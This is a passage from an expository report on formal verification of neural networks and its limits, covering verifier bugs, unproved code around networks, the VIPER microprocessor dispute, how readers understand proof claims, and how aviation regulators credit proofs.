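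### The verifier

A verifier can contain bugs, and a result of "proved" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. To expose such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points while resisting the usual searches for counterexamples, which produced 206 well-hidden counterexamples. If a verifier reports that a property is proved when one of these counterexamples violates it, the verifier is wrong.

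In a test of four verifiers, three "proved" properties that were false, though only on a few types of network. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties of one network in at least one of its operating modes. Both tools relied on the same software library, which handled one way of averaging neighboring values incorrectly. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. An authority that used one of these tools to check the other could have received the same wrong answer twice, so it needs to know whether its verifiers share code.

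An older version of a third tool, Marabou, falsely proved 19 of 20 properties of two vision transformers. Its developers suspected a fault in its connection to a commercial optimization program, but nobody identified the cause. Marabou had also reported complete success on a set of transformer problems at the 2023 competition, but the organizers later found those results unsound.

The annual competition now includes problems of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues note that every problem in the set has a counterexample, so a "proved" verdict probably indicates a bug. A tool that passes may still have bugs in operations that the test networks do not use. Checking a separate certificate for each proof, as described in the previous section, protects better because it works even if nobody anticipated the bug.

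Rounding makes it hard to decide when a verifier has made a mistake. Since 2026, the competition organizers have run every counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program. If a counterexample violates the property only when they allow an output error of 0.0001, they neither penalize the tool that found it nor use it to overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation. A certificate should therefore name the software and hardware for which it holds.

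### Code outside the proof

Conventional software provides a well-studied precedent. Distributed systems run on several computers and must keep their data consistent when some machines or connections fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three such systems whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

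None of these bugs was in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code connecting the protocols to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The proofs had apparently been effective, and the remaining bugs were concentrated at the boundaries of what had been proved. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing kit for those boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

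In a machine-learning product, the software around the network resizes images, converts units, fills in missing readings and passes the network's output to a motor or a screen. A manufacturer with a valid proof can do less testing of the network property that the proof covers, but it has good reason to test the surrounding software more.

### Sensors, physics and other people

A proof about a controller takes the controller's sensor readings as given. The pump from the previous section has a ceiling of 40 units on the drug concentration. If its sensor reads 3 units too low, the controller behaves exactly as proved but lets the true concentration approach 43.

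An error in the physical model has a similar effect. Suppose the concentration is 10, and a dosing network orders the largest dose that fits under the same ceiling of 40, which should raise the concentration by 30. If the patient's concentration rises 20% more than the model predicts, it increases by 36 and reaches 46, which violates the specification even though the modeled patient satisfies it.

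Sensor errors of this kind have caused disasters in systems without neural networks or proofs. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2019 that a sensor on Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, had overstated the angle between the wing and the airflow by about 21 degrees. Flight-control software that relied on this one sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A proof that the software responded correctly to its input would not have prevented the crash.

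Designers can also be wrong about how people behave. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the vehicle had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Formal models of safe driving rely on similar assumptions, such as how hard the car in front can brake.

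A change in the data affects some guarantees and not others. If older patients become more common on a ward, a proof that covers every age from 18 to 89 still holds, but a statistical guarantee may fail. Suppose the pump's limit is unsafe in one case in a thousand for the original patients and in one in ten for a new group. If the new group makes up only 5% of the ward, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.6%, six times the original rate.

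A network's output may not show that an input is outside the set the proof covers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list what their networks do with such inputs. Their shortest-path network outputs 4,096 for every greater distance, and their income tax network becomes less and less accurate as income rises above $2 million. They also give a check for each network that takes little computation, such as flagging a distance of exactly 4,096 or an income above the limit. Such checks can detect an impossible input, but not a plausible reading from a faulty sensor.

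### Certificates in an attacker's hands

Some systems report a certified distance with each answer, and Cullen and colleagues found that attackers can exploit it. Their attacks using these distances often succeeded with smaller alterations, which are harder to notice, than comparable methods produced. The researchers recommend keeping certificates confidential and worry that certificates may give non-experts a false sense of security.

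The attacks do not contradict the certificates, because the successful alterations lie outside the certified distance. Cullen and colleagues gave their simulated attackers detailed access to the models, so the results are weaker evidence about outsiders who see only the answers. A manufacturer can still submit its evidence to an authority in confidence, but it has less reason to make the product show every user a certified distance.

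### Are guarantees against small changes worth having?

Mangal and colleagues summarize two objections that critics have made to certified robustness. One is that the guarantee assumes too weak an attacker, because real attackers do not have to keep their changes small. The other is that it assumes too strong an attacker, because few people can adjust every pixel that reaches a network.

Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. Nobody can define mathematically when two pictures look alike to a person, so researchers need a numerical substitute, and resistance to small changes provides a basis for resisting other kinds of change. A proof also ends the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defense. They cite work suggesting that more robust vision can make a whole control system provably safer, but acknowledge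 that the link between a robust model and a safe system is relatively unexplored.

Whether robustness to small input changes should be a minimum requirement depends on the inputs. Suppose a dosing network receives a patient's temperature from a thermometer accurate to 0.2 degrees. If the dose changes sharply within those 0.2 degrees, the network is defective even if nobody attacks it, and a guarantee can rule out this defect. In a photograph, however, a limit of 2/255 on the change in each color value may not match any real disturbance. Glare, rain or a sticker on a sign can easily exceed it, and an attacker who can change the camera's digital output that precisely could probably replace the whole picture.

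A minimum requirement also should not make the product much worse in other ways. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy and certified robustness do not conflict in theory if examples of different classes are far enough apart. Current networks fall well short of this ideal. On TinyImageNet, a more varied collection of small photographs, Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained to withstand changes of only 1/255 classified 41.2% of test images correctly, and the verifier could confirm 27.8% as both correct and stable.

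The certified score also depends on how much the verifier can compute. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network for changes of 2/255 classifies 85.4% of images correctly, against 83.5% for the original, but its certified score is lower, at 60.3% against 66.0%. Part of this drop may come from the verifier, which ran out of time on 14% of the images for the wider network and 7% for the original.

The reply by Mangal and colleagues therefore holds when the permitted change represents a known measurement error. A counterexample within that error is a good reason to reject a product or send it back for repair, and a proof that none exists rules out one kind of defect. For cameras, the developer would first have to explain which real disturbance the limit on permitted change represents, and how many more mistakes the system makes on unaltered images because of the special training.

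### Who can check each assumption

Most of these checks require engineering records, access to the finished product, or data from its use, but few require an authority to read a mathematical proof.

| Assumption | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the hazard | Safety engineers and expert users, such as doctors or pilots | Compare it with the list of known hazards; look for dangerous behavior that would still satisfy it |
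| The permitted inputs cover the operating domain | Developer and regulator | Compare the limits with recorded operating data; test what happens outside them |
| The deployed network behaves like the proved one | Developer and independent test laboratory | Bound the rounding error; record the exact software, chip and settings; repeat the check after every change |
| The verifier is sound | Independent laboratory or the authority itself | Check certificates with a separate program; run the verifier on problems with known answers |
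| The surrounding code is correct | Software assessors | Test conversions, missing data, crashes and communication failures |
| The sensors are accurate | Equipment engineers and maintenance staff | Calibrate them; compare independent sensors; simulate faults |
| The physical model is accurate | Specialists in the field | Compare its predictions with measurements from real patients, vehicles or machines |
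| People behave as the model assumes | Human-factors specialists and accident investigators | Observe real use; study incidents and near misses |
| The data still resemble the original sample | Operator and manufacturer | Track inputs and failure rates after the product goes on sale |
| Published certificates do not help attackers | Security testers | Test the product with an attacker who has the published information |

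## How are proof claims worded, and how are they understood?

Most people who rely on a proof never see its assumptions, only a sentence about the proof in an advertisement, a contract or an application for approval. Around 1990, a British dispute over a microprocessor centred on such a sentence, after researchers had examined which parts of the advertised proof existed. Machine-learning researchers now disagree in a similar way about the word "certified". Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test how readers without mathematical training understand such words.

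### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER, short for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. It was intended for uses in which a fault could kill people, such as aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems. The designers kept the chip simple so they could reason about it mathematically, and made it stop whenever it detected an error.

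RSRE's director, Nigel Hughes, called VIPER "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to an article in *The Independent* reprinted in the RISKS Digest (1991), a newsletter on computer failures. Advertisements were more specific. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Avra Cohn, quotes one from 1988 stating that "the gate-level logic design has been proven to conform to this specification". Gates are the elementary circuits that make up a chip, so this claim covered the whole design.

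The designers described VIPER at four levels:

1. The top level specifies what each instruction does to the memory and to the registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use.
2. The major-state level breaks each instruction into steps, such as fetching it and reading from memory.
3. The block level divides the chip into units, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit.
4. The gate level describes the circuit that the manufacturers built.

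The advertisement would have been true if an unbroken chain of proofs had connected the top level to the gates. Brock and Hunt (1991) examined that chain for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

Only the link between the top two levels had a complete proof. An RSRE designer first proved it by hand. RSRE had hired Cohn's group to check the design with a proof assistant, and she found errors in the major-state description that invalidated his proof. Her own proof, based on a corrected description, took six months and more than a million inference steps, but it did not need to cover how the chip adds or compares numbers, because both levels use the same expression for the arithmetic unit.

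Cohn next tried to connect the top level directly to the block level, which does describe the arithmetic. She derived what the block model does for every type of instruction, but did not prove that these results match the specification. Resources were limited, and nobody had yet developed the theory of bit strings that the proof needed. RSRE's designers read through her results and found no obvious errors.

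RSRE relied on simulation for the link from blocks to gates. Its method, called intelligent exhaustion, reduces the number of tests by finding inputs that don't affect the output. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test can replace two. A set of tests that covers every possible input in this way is as conclusive as a proof. But RSRE never showed that its roughly 6,000 test patterns covered every case. The 32-bit arithmetic unit was also too large for the method, so the engineers tested it in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit.

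Even a complete chain of proofs could not have shown that resetting the chip worked, or that the chip would stop when the memory failed to respond in time, because the top-level specification did not cover these safety features.

### From warning to writ

Cohn (1988), in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, reported that the block-level proof was only partly complete and cautioned against careless use of the word "verification". Manufacturers had already built the chips, and sellers were advertising them, when she began to analyze the block model. She warned that the results could be catastrophic if people took the advertised claims as assurances that the design could not fail.

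Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They accepted that RSRE had verified it in the traditional engineering sense, through extensive simulation and informal checks. In a foreword to their report, RSRE's project leader, John Kershaw, conceded that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device. He remained confident in the chip. He added that in August 1989 RSRE had repeated the gate-level check on a newer version with a better tool, and that this check had confirmed everything except one set of comparison circuits.

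By July 1990, Teknis International Railroad Systems, a VIPER customer, was threatening to sue. It was using the chip to control signals and crossings in an A$12 million project for the Australian National Railway Commission. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) forwarded a *Computer Weekly* article in which a Teknis manager said he was surprised by the critical reports, which he had learned of 18 months after the company began working with the chip. The ministry replied that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words" and that nothing is absolutely fail-safe.

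Teknis also threatened Charter Technologies, the small company that the ministry had licensed to exploit VIPER commercially. In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that the ministry had carelessly misled it about what the chip could do and how large its market was. Charter alleged that nobody had proved the design and that it had therefore wasted money, staff and time. The ministry denied this and required Charter to post £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter stopped trading on May 2, abandoned the lawsuit and arranged to go into voluntary liquidation on June 4. Its managing director blamed the losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to extend or renew unrelated contracts.

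Charter had also spread the claim. According to Cohn, its December 1987 brochure advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Charter later said it did not see her findings until mid-1989, which would mean it had sold a proof it had no way to check.

In its public defense, the ministry told Parliament in May 1991 that it had verified VIPER by the best methods available and that nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard 1991, the official record). Both statements could be true of a chip without a proof, so they did not address whether a proof existed. Charter had a better argument about the market for the chip. In 1988 a minister expected the ministry to use VIPER in critical defense equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988), but in May 1991 another minister said that none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used the chip.

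No court ruled on the writ, so the case is not a precedent. Whether a buyer may rely on "proven" as a statement of fact was still a question for the general law of misleading claims. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991) saw the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) distinguishes formal proof, the logicians' standard, from the rigorous argument that mathematicians accept. The advertised chain from specification to gates had gaps by either standard, because nobody had shown that the two partial links were complete. MacKenzie also warns that the commercial and regulatory environment gives people an incentive to claim certainty. VIPER's sellers had such an incentive, because a new British defense standard appeared to favor mathematically proven designs.

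Cohn proposed that anyone who calls a system "verified" should state which features the specification omits, how detailed the models are, and what the proof assumes about normal operation. Under this rule, the 1988 advertisement could have claimed a machine-checked proof that connects the two most abstract descriptions of the chip and does not cover its arithmetic.

### "Certified" as a claim about security

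Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about machine learning in *Position*. They argue that phrases such as "certified defense" suggest that a model is secure, but certified robustness does not yet make it so. Researchers often describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to cause an error. This is accurate only if the model's original answer was right, and as the altered stop sign showed, a wrong answer can have a certificate too. Researchers know the right answers for their test images, but the operator of a product does not know them for the inputs the product receives.

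Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always favors the same class, with a probability of 0.75. Under randomized smoothing with a noise level of σ = 0.5, every image, including those the classifier gets wrong, would receive a certified distance of 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34.

They expect this misunderstanding to do practical harm. A company that believes its model is certified against attack may see no need for other security measures, even though the usual certificates are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture. They warn that the result could be "security theater". In their view, the only reliable information an operator can act on at present is that an input has no certificate.

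Cullen and colleagues agree that a limited guarantee still improves security, but think that users may relax other precautions because of it and end up no safer. They also say that, as the technology spreads, managers who don't know the limits of such guarantees will read the claims, even if certification researchers write for specialists who do know them.

The argument about the theorem is sound, because the definition doesn't require a stable answer to be correct. The argument about readers is a prediction that Cullen and colleagues don't test with an experiment. They instead cite differential privacy, another field with mathematical guarantees, where researchers have studied what users understand.

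### What readers make of a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, give the definition. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ in at most one person's entry, and any set S of possible results. An algorithm A, which adds random noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

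Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so someone who sees the result learns little about that person.

The guarantee covers only what the algorithm releases, so its value depends on where noise is added. In the "local" version, each person's device adds noise before sending the data, so the organization collecting the data never holds exact records. In the "central" version, the organization stores exact records and adds noise only to what it publishes. The theorem still holds if a hacker breaks into the organization's database and reads the exact records.

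Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic papers. Most did not distinguish between its two versions. The researchers condensed them into six typical descriptions and showed each of 1,208 online workers one of these or none. The workers imagined that someone had asked for their salary or medical records, and judged whether the data could reach hackers, the police and other parties.

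Every description raised respondents' expectations of at least one kind of protection. One description, in which people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset", multiplied the odds that a respondent thought the data was safe from hackers by about 2.6. That belief is correct for a typical local system but wrong for a typical central one. On average, respondents correctly judged fewer than half of the disclosures for a local system and about half for a central one. No description made respondents significantly more willing to share their data.

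In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) looked for better wording. Their 698 respondents each read one of eight explanations, for either the local or the central version, and answered five true-or-false questions about who could see their data. Some explanations included a table, modeled on food labels, that listed who could and could not see the data. These explanations raised scores by about one correct answer compared with one of the best texts from earlier research. New texts without a table did not improve scores significantly. The comparison favors the tables somewhat, because they directly answered the test questions. Numbers may not help everyone either, since *We Need a Standard* (2025) cites research in which people with low numeracy often struggled with numerical explanations of risk.

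Smart and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how well they understood the explanation. These ratings were almost unrelated to their scores (a rank correlation of 0.085, where 1 would be perfect agreement). One text, which combined a short account of the method with a metaphor about disguising data, made people feel that they understood more but did not significantly improve their scores. To learn whether a claim misleads, a regulator should therefore ask readers what the guarantee covers rather than whether they find it clear.

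In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested a claim much closer to those made about machine learning. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's advisor invest any part of it. One group had a human advisor. The other groups had a fictional AI advisor called FinBot, presented either without evidence of quality, with a certificate from the inspection body TÜV, or with a statement that the company had mathematically verified it.

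| FinBot's evidence of quality | Average trust (1–5) | Average investment | Felt understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | €51,673 | 2.95 |
| Certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | 3.16 |
| Mathematical verification | 3.04 | €56,020 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and investment were not statistically significant. Only the last column shows a significant difference. People who read about a proof were more convinced that they knew how FinBot worked, but Tausch and colleagues did not test whether they actually did.

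This result is weak evidence against the fear that the word "proven" automatically wins trust. It is weak because the money was imaginary and because a real advertisement might leave out the text's warning that verification did not ensure appropriate standards and processes in FinBot's work.

### Three claims beside their theorems

Researchers have less reason than sellers to exaggerate, but they too use phrases that imply more than their proofs establish. The following examples come from the studies above.

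| Claim | Theorem | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy offers "provable privacy guarantees" (Smart and colleagues) | One person's data can change the probability of any released result only within the limits set by ε and δ | Hackers cannot obtain the records |
| Certified defenses guarantee "the absence of a family of potential attacks" (Cullen and colleagues) | No input within a distance r of this one receives a different answer | The answer is right, and nobody has altered the input |
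| A fully verified AI system is "guaranteed to work correctly in all situations" (Tausch and colleagues) | Every possible input satisfies one stated formula | The advice is good |

The papers by Smart and colleagues and by Cullen and colleagues explain the limits at length, but an advertiser who copied only the quoted phrases would omit those explanations.

The claim about AI systems in general is the furthest from its theorem. Tausch and colleagues give an example of a property that a verifier could prove for a financial advisor:

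for every x, (RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))) and (RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x))).

Here x stands for the customer's answers, f(x) for the recommended portfolio, and the arrow for "if … then". They say that such an advisor recommends riskier portfolios only to customers who say they are comfortable with risk, but the formula does not guarantee this. If a customer is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking, neither condition applies, and the advisor could recommend a high-risk portfolio without violating the formula. To match the explanation, the second half of the formula would need to be "if the portfolio is high-risk, then the customer is risk-seeking".

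Proof claims can be worded more carefully even for readers without mathematical training. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains the guarantee to them in terms of what an adversary could learn. After a knowledgeable adversary sees the published result, their belief about whether a particular person is in the dataset will, with high probability, change by at most a fixed amount. This wording makes clear that the adversary sees the published result, not the stored records.

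FinBot's description could be just as specific. In the experiment, it promised that the AI "reliably delivers the results it is supposed to deliver". Suppose a bank had proved the first half of the formula for a real advisor of this kind. It could then write:

> We have proved that a mathematical model of FinBot always recommends a portfolio from our "low-risk" list if your answers to our questionnaire place you in our "risk-averse" group. We have not proved anything about recommendations to other customers. The proof also does not show that our questionnaire measures your attitude to risk correctly, that our website runs exactly the model we checked, or that a portfolio on the list will keep its value.

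The first two sentences state everything the bank proved. The others warn against wrong conclusions that a customer might draw. Given the results of Smart and colleagues, the bank might do better to present these warnings as a table of situations, with entries such as "Your low-risk portfolio loses value: not covered". It could then ask a sample of customers which losses they think the proof rules out.

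## How does aviation give credit for proofs?

Readers can learn from a carefully worded claim what a proof covers, but not which tests the developer may skip. Civil aviation has written rules on this for conventional software. Neural networks do not fit those rules, and regulators in Europe and the US are now working out how to treat them.

### Objectives and tests in DO-178C

Manufacturers usually gain approval for aircraft software by following DO-178C, a standard issued in 2011 by the US organization RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The standard assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect on safety). Manufacturers must meet more objectives for software whose failure would be more severe.

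The objectives cover each step of software development. Developers turn the aircraft system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into a design with low-level requirements, then into source code, and finally into the executable code that the onboard computer runs. They must show that the result of each step complies with the previous one, using reviews and analyses for the requirements, design and source code, and tests for the executable code.

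Developers must also show that they have tested enough. They confirm that every requirement has a test, then measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercised. Suppose a program deploys a brake if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each condition true alone. If no test reaches some part of the program, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

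Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that verification can cost up to seven times as much as a project's other development work. A proof that replaces tests can therefore save an aircraft manufacturer money.

### What a proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out how developers may use formal methods. It recognizes three kinds: theorem proving; model checking, which explores every behavior of a model; and abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of values, much as interval bounds for neural networks do. Cofer and Miller illustrate all three on the same flight guidance system in *DO 333 case studies*.

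A function might keep the commands sent to a control surface between −20 and 20 degrees. Its low-level requirement might be that the output is always in this range and equals the input whenever the input is in range. A proof covers every command that the computer can represent, whereas a unit test, which checks one small part of a program, tries only a few.

Airbus uses such proofs in place of some unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Engineers write the requirements in logic and the function in the programming language C, and a tool tries to prove that the function meets the requirements. Airbus started before DO-333 existed and had to agree with the authorities on this approach as an alternative to the standard.

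Measuring how much code the tests exercise makes no sense if there are no tests. As Moy and Ledinot explain, DO-333 therefore has four other tasks that serve the same purpose:

| Possible gap | What the developer must do instead |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Prove each requirement completely and justify every assumption |
| Missing requirements | Show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output |
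| Unintended functions | Show that the outputs depend only on the inputs named in the design |
| Code that serves no requirement | Find it by review or by an analysis other than a formal one |

Formal methods can only partly do the second task, because they cannot detect every missing requirement. For the control surface, a developer can show that the requirement specifies an output for every command, but that check would not reveal a missing limit on how fast the surface moves.

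Dassault Aviation experimented with proofs that abnormal inputs cannot violate a few hundred conditions in the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. One tool proved about 85% of the conditions, and others proved the rest. Setting up the analysis took roughly a month of work and saved roughly a month for each software release, so the method saved time overall only when Dassault repeated it. The proofs replaced manual analysis rather than tests, since Dassault had never tested these conditions.

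### The conditions for credit

In 2010, while the supplement was still a draft, Brown, Delseny and colleagues set out three conditions that a formal analysis should meet in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developer must describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of values that a sensor can deliver. Someone must also check that the formal statement either matches the written requirement or is stricter.

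A compiler translates source code into the instructions that run, so a developer who proves a property of the source code must also show that the translation preserves it. Airbus does this by analyzing the code its compiler produces.

Credit for a proof also depends on the tool that produced it. DO-330, a companion document, covers tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for its output to count as evidence. According to NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT*, formal-methods tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA funded trial qualifications of two between 2014 and 2016. Wagner and Cofer looked into a route that takes less work, in which the tool produces a certificate and the developer qualifies only the small program that checks it. This approach would also suit neural-network verifiers that can produce certificates.

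Brown and colleagues state that "testing will always remain mandatory", even when a proof meets all these conditions, and that it will be the main way to verify the executable code. Formal analysis can replace tests for some properties, such as the longest time a program can take or the most memory it can use for temporary data. But Airbus still tests how the parts work together, including their timing and interaction with the hardware. Credit for a proof applies to particular requirements and never to the whole product.

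### Why neural networks do not fit

DO-178C assumes that people write down what the software should do and can trace each part of the code back to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why neither assumption holds for a neural network. Its intended behavior comes partly from the training data, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement. Test coverage also loses its meaning, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

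The NASA researcher Alwyn Goodloe writes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that the underlying difficulty is the lack of specifications for tasks such as recognizing pictures. Under DO-333, a proof that a network is robust to small changes in its input could meet a robustness requirement, but it could not show that the requirements cover everything the network is supposed to do.

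The program that multiplies inputs by weights is ordinary software, and a developer could meet every DO-178C objective for it. The network could still give wrong answers, because the mistakes would be in the weights.

Goodloe recommends starting with functions that engineers already know how to specify. Collision avoidance qualifies because conventional software can already do it. Engineers don't yet know how to specify object recognition in camera images, although that is where machine learning offers the most.

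### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with learning assurance, a set of activities meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained network must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new or slightly altered inputs. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model, turning the diagram into a W.

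One objective in EASA's March 2024 guidance calls for numerical bounds on generalization, meaning how well the network performs on inputs it was not trained on. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the techniques being explored for meeting this objective. They also report that EASA will at first accept only networks at level C or below that learn from examples with known answers and finish learning before they enter service. A developer cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. If the hardware or software that runs the network changes, the developer must work out which objectives to assess again.

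EASA began to turn this guidance into rules on November 10, 2025, with a proposal called NPA 2025-07. EASA (2026) describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. In June 2026, EASA also proposed a new edition of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that work with little or no human intervention. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, is to apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. In the meantime, EASA can set special conditions for individual applicants.

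Since 2019, a joint industry committee of EUROCAE and the US-based engineering society SAE has been writing a standard to go with such rules. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments in a first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the document as a draft, due on December 31.

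The first edition will cover only levels C and D, and only networks that do not learn in service. It will also leave out information security and human factors. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for the functions whose failure would be most dangerous, where a proof might matter most.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. It agrees with each applicant on what evidence a novel system needs and records the agreement in an "issue paper".

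Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace, where one of them works. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is level D. Collins described the network, the conditions in which it would operate, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing requirements. Like EASA, the FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one component.

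EASA is mainly concerned that ED-324 may come too late for the new European rules. The FAA thinks it focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the network that goes into the aircraft.

The FAA's preference may favor proofs, because a proof concerns the finished network rather than how it was made. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics: precision, behavior inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of the data. A verifier could bound sensitivity throughout a region of inputs and check any behavior that engineers can specify. Expected error and confidence depend on how often different inputs occur, so they require sampling.

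How much evidence is enough is still an open question. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) was written for NASA to inform the FAA and the industry. It lists formal methods as relevant evidence but leaves aside how much evidence each level of criticality requires.

### Bearing life and the ISO standard

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial network in a project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. The network estimated the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and maintenance staff would use the estimates on the ground. *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help assess some objectives of learning assurance, namely that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. But the tools need further development before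 they can handle larger networks with many inputs.

A stability requirement for such a network might be that a 1% change in the vibration readings never changes the estimate by more than 10 hours. Another sensible requirement is that stronger vibration never lengthens the estimated life. A network that always predicts 500 hours would satisfy both, so the developer still needs measurements from real bearings to show that the estimates are accurate. Using the network on the ground gives staff time to question a strange result, but an estimate that is too long could leave a worn bearing in an aircraft.

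ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, provides a general method for this kind of work. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust, and it covers four kinds of property:

- Stability is about whether the output stays the same when the input changes within a given region.
- Sensitivity is about how much the output can vary.
- Relevance is about which inputs influence the output.
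- Reachability is about whether a system controlled by the network can enter a given set of states, such as a collision.

The standard gives developers and authorities a common vocabulary for stating what a proof establishes. It applies to neural networks in any industry, so it does not specify how much vibration error a bearing estimator must tolerate or which aviation tests a proof may replace.

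### Safety Nets

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies a function that already has a complete specification. Its networks, like the ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified, compress large tables of advice on avoiding collisions. The tables list the best advice for a grid of situations, defined by quantities such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The study uses two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

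The researchers trained networks to reproduce the tables and then ran them on every grid point. Wherever a network's advice differed from the table's, they stored the table's advice in a list of exceptions. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is on the list, the system uses the stored advice, and otherwise it uses the network.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
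|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exception list | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Average time per decision on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The combined system matches the tables at every grid point because the exceptions correct every mismatch. Christensen and colleagues argue that their method satisfies EASA's objectives on generalization and on verification against requirements, regardless of how well the network performs. This is their reading of the guidance, not a decision by EASA. They also warn that wrong advice could have catastrophic consequences. If EASA agreed that the consequences could be catastrophic, the function would belong to level A, for which the agency does not yet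 accept neural networks.

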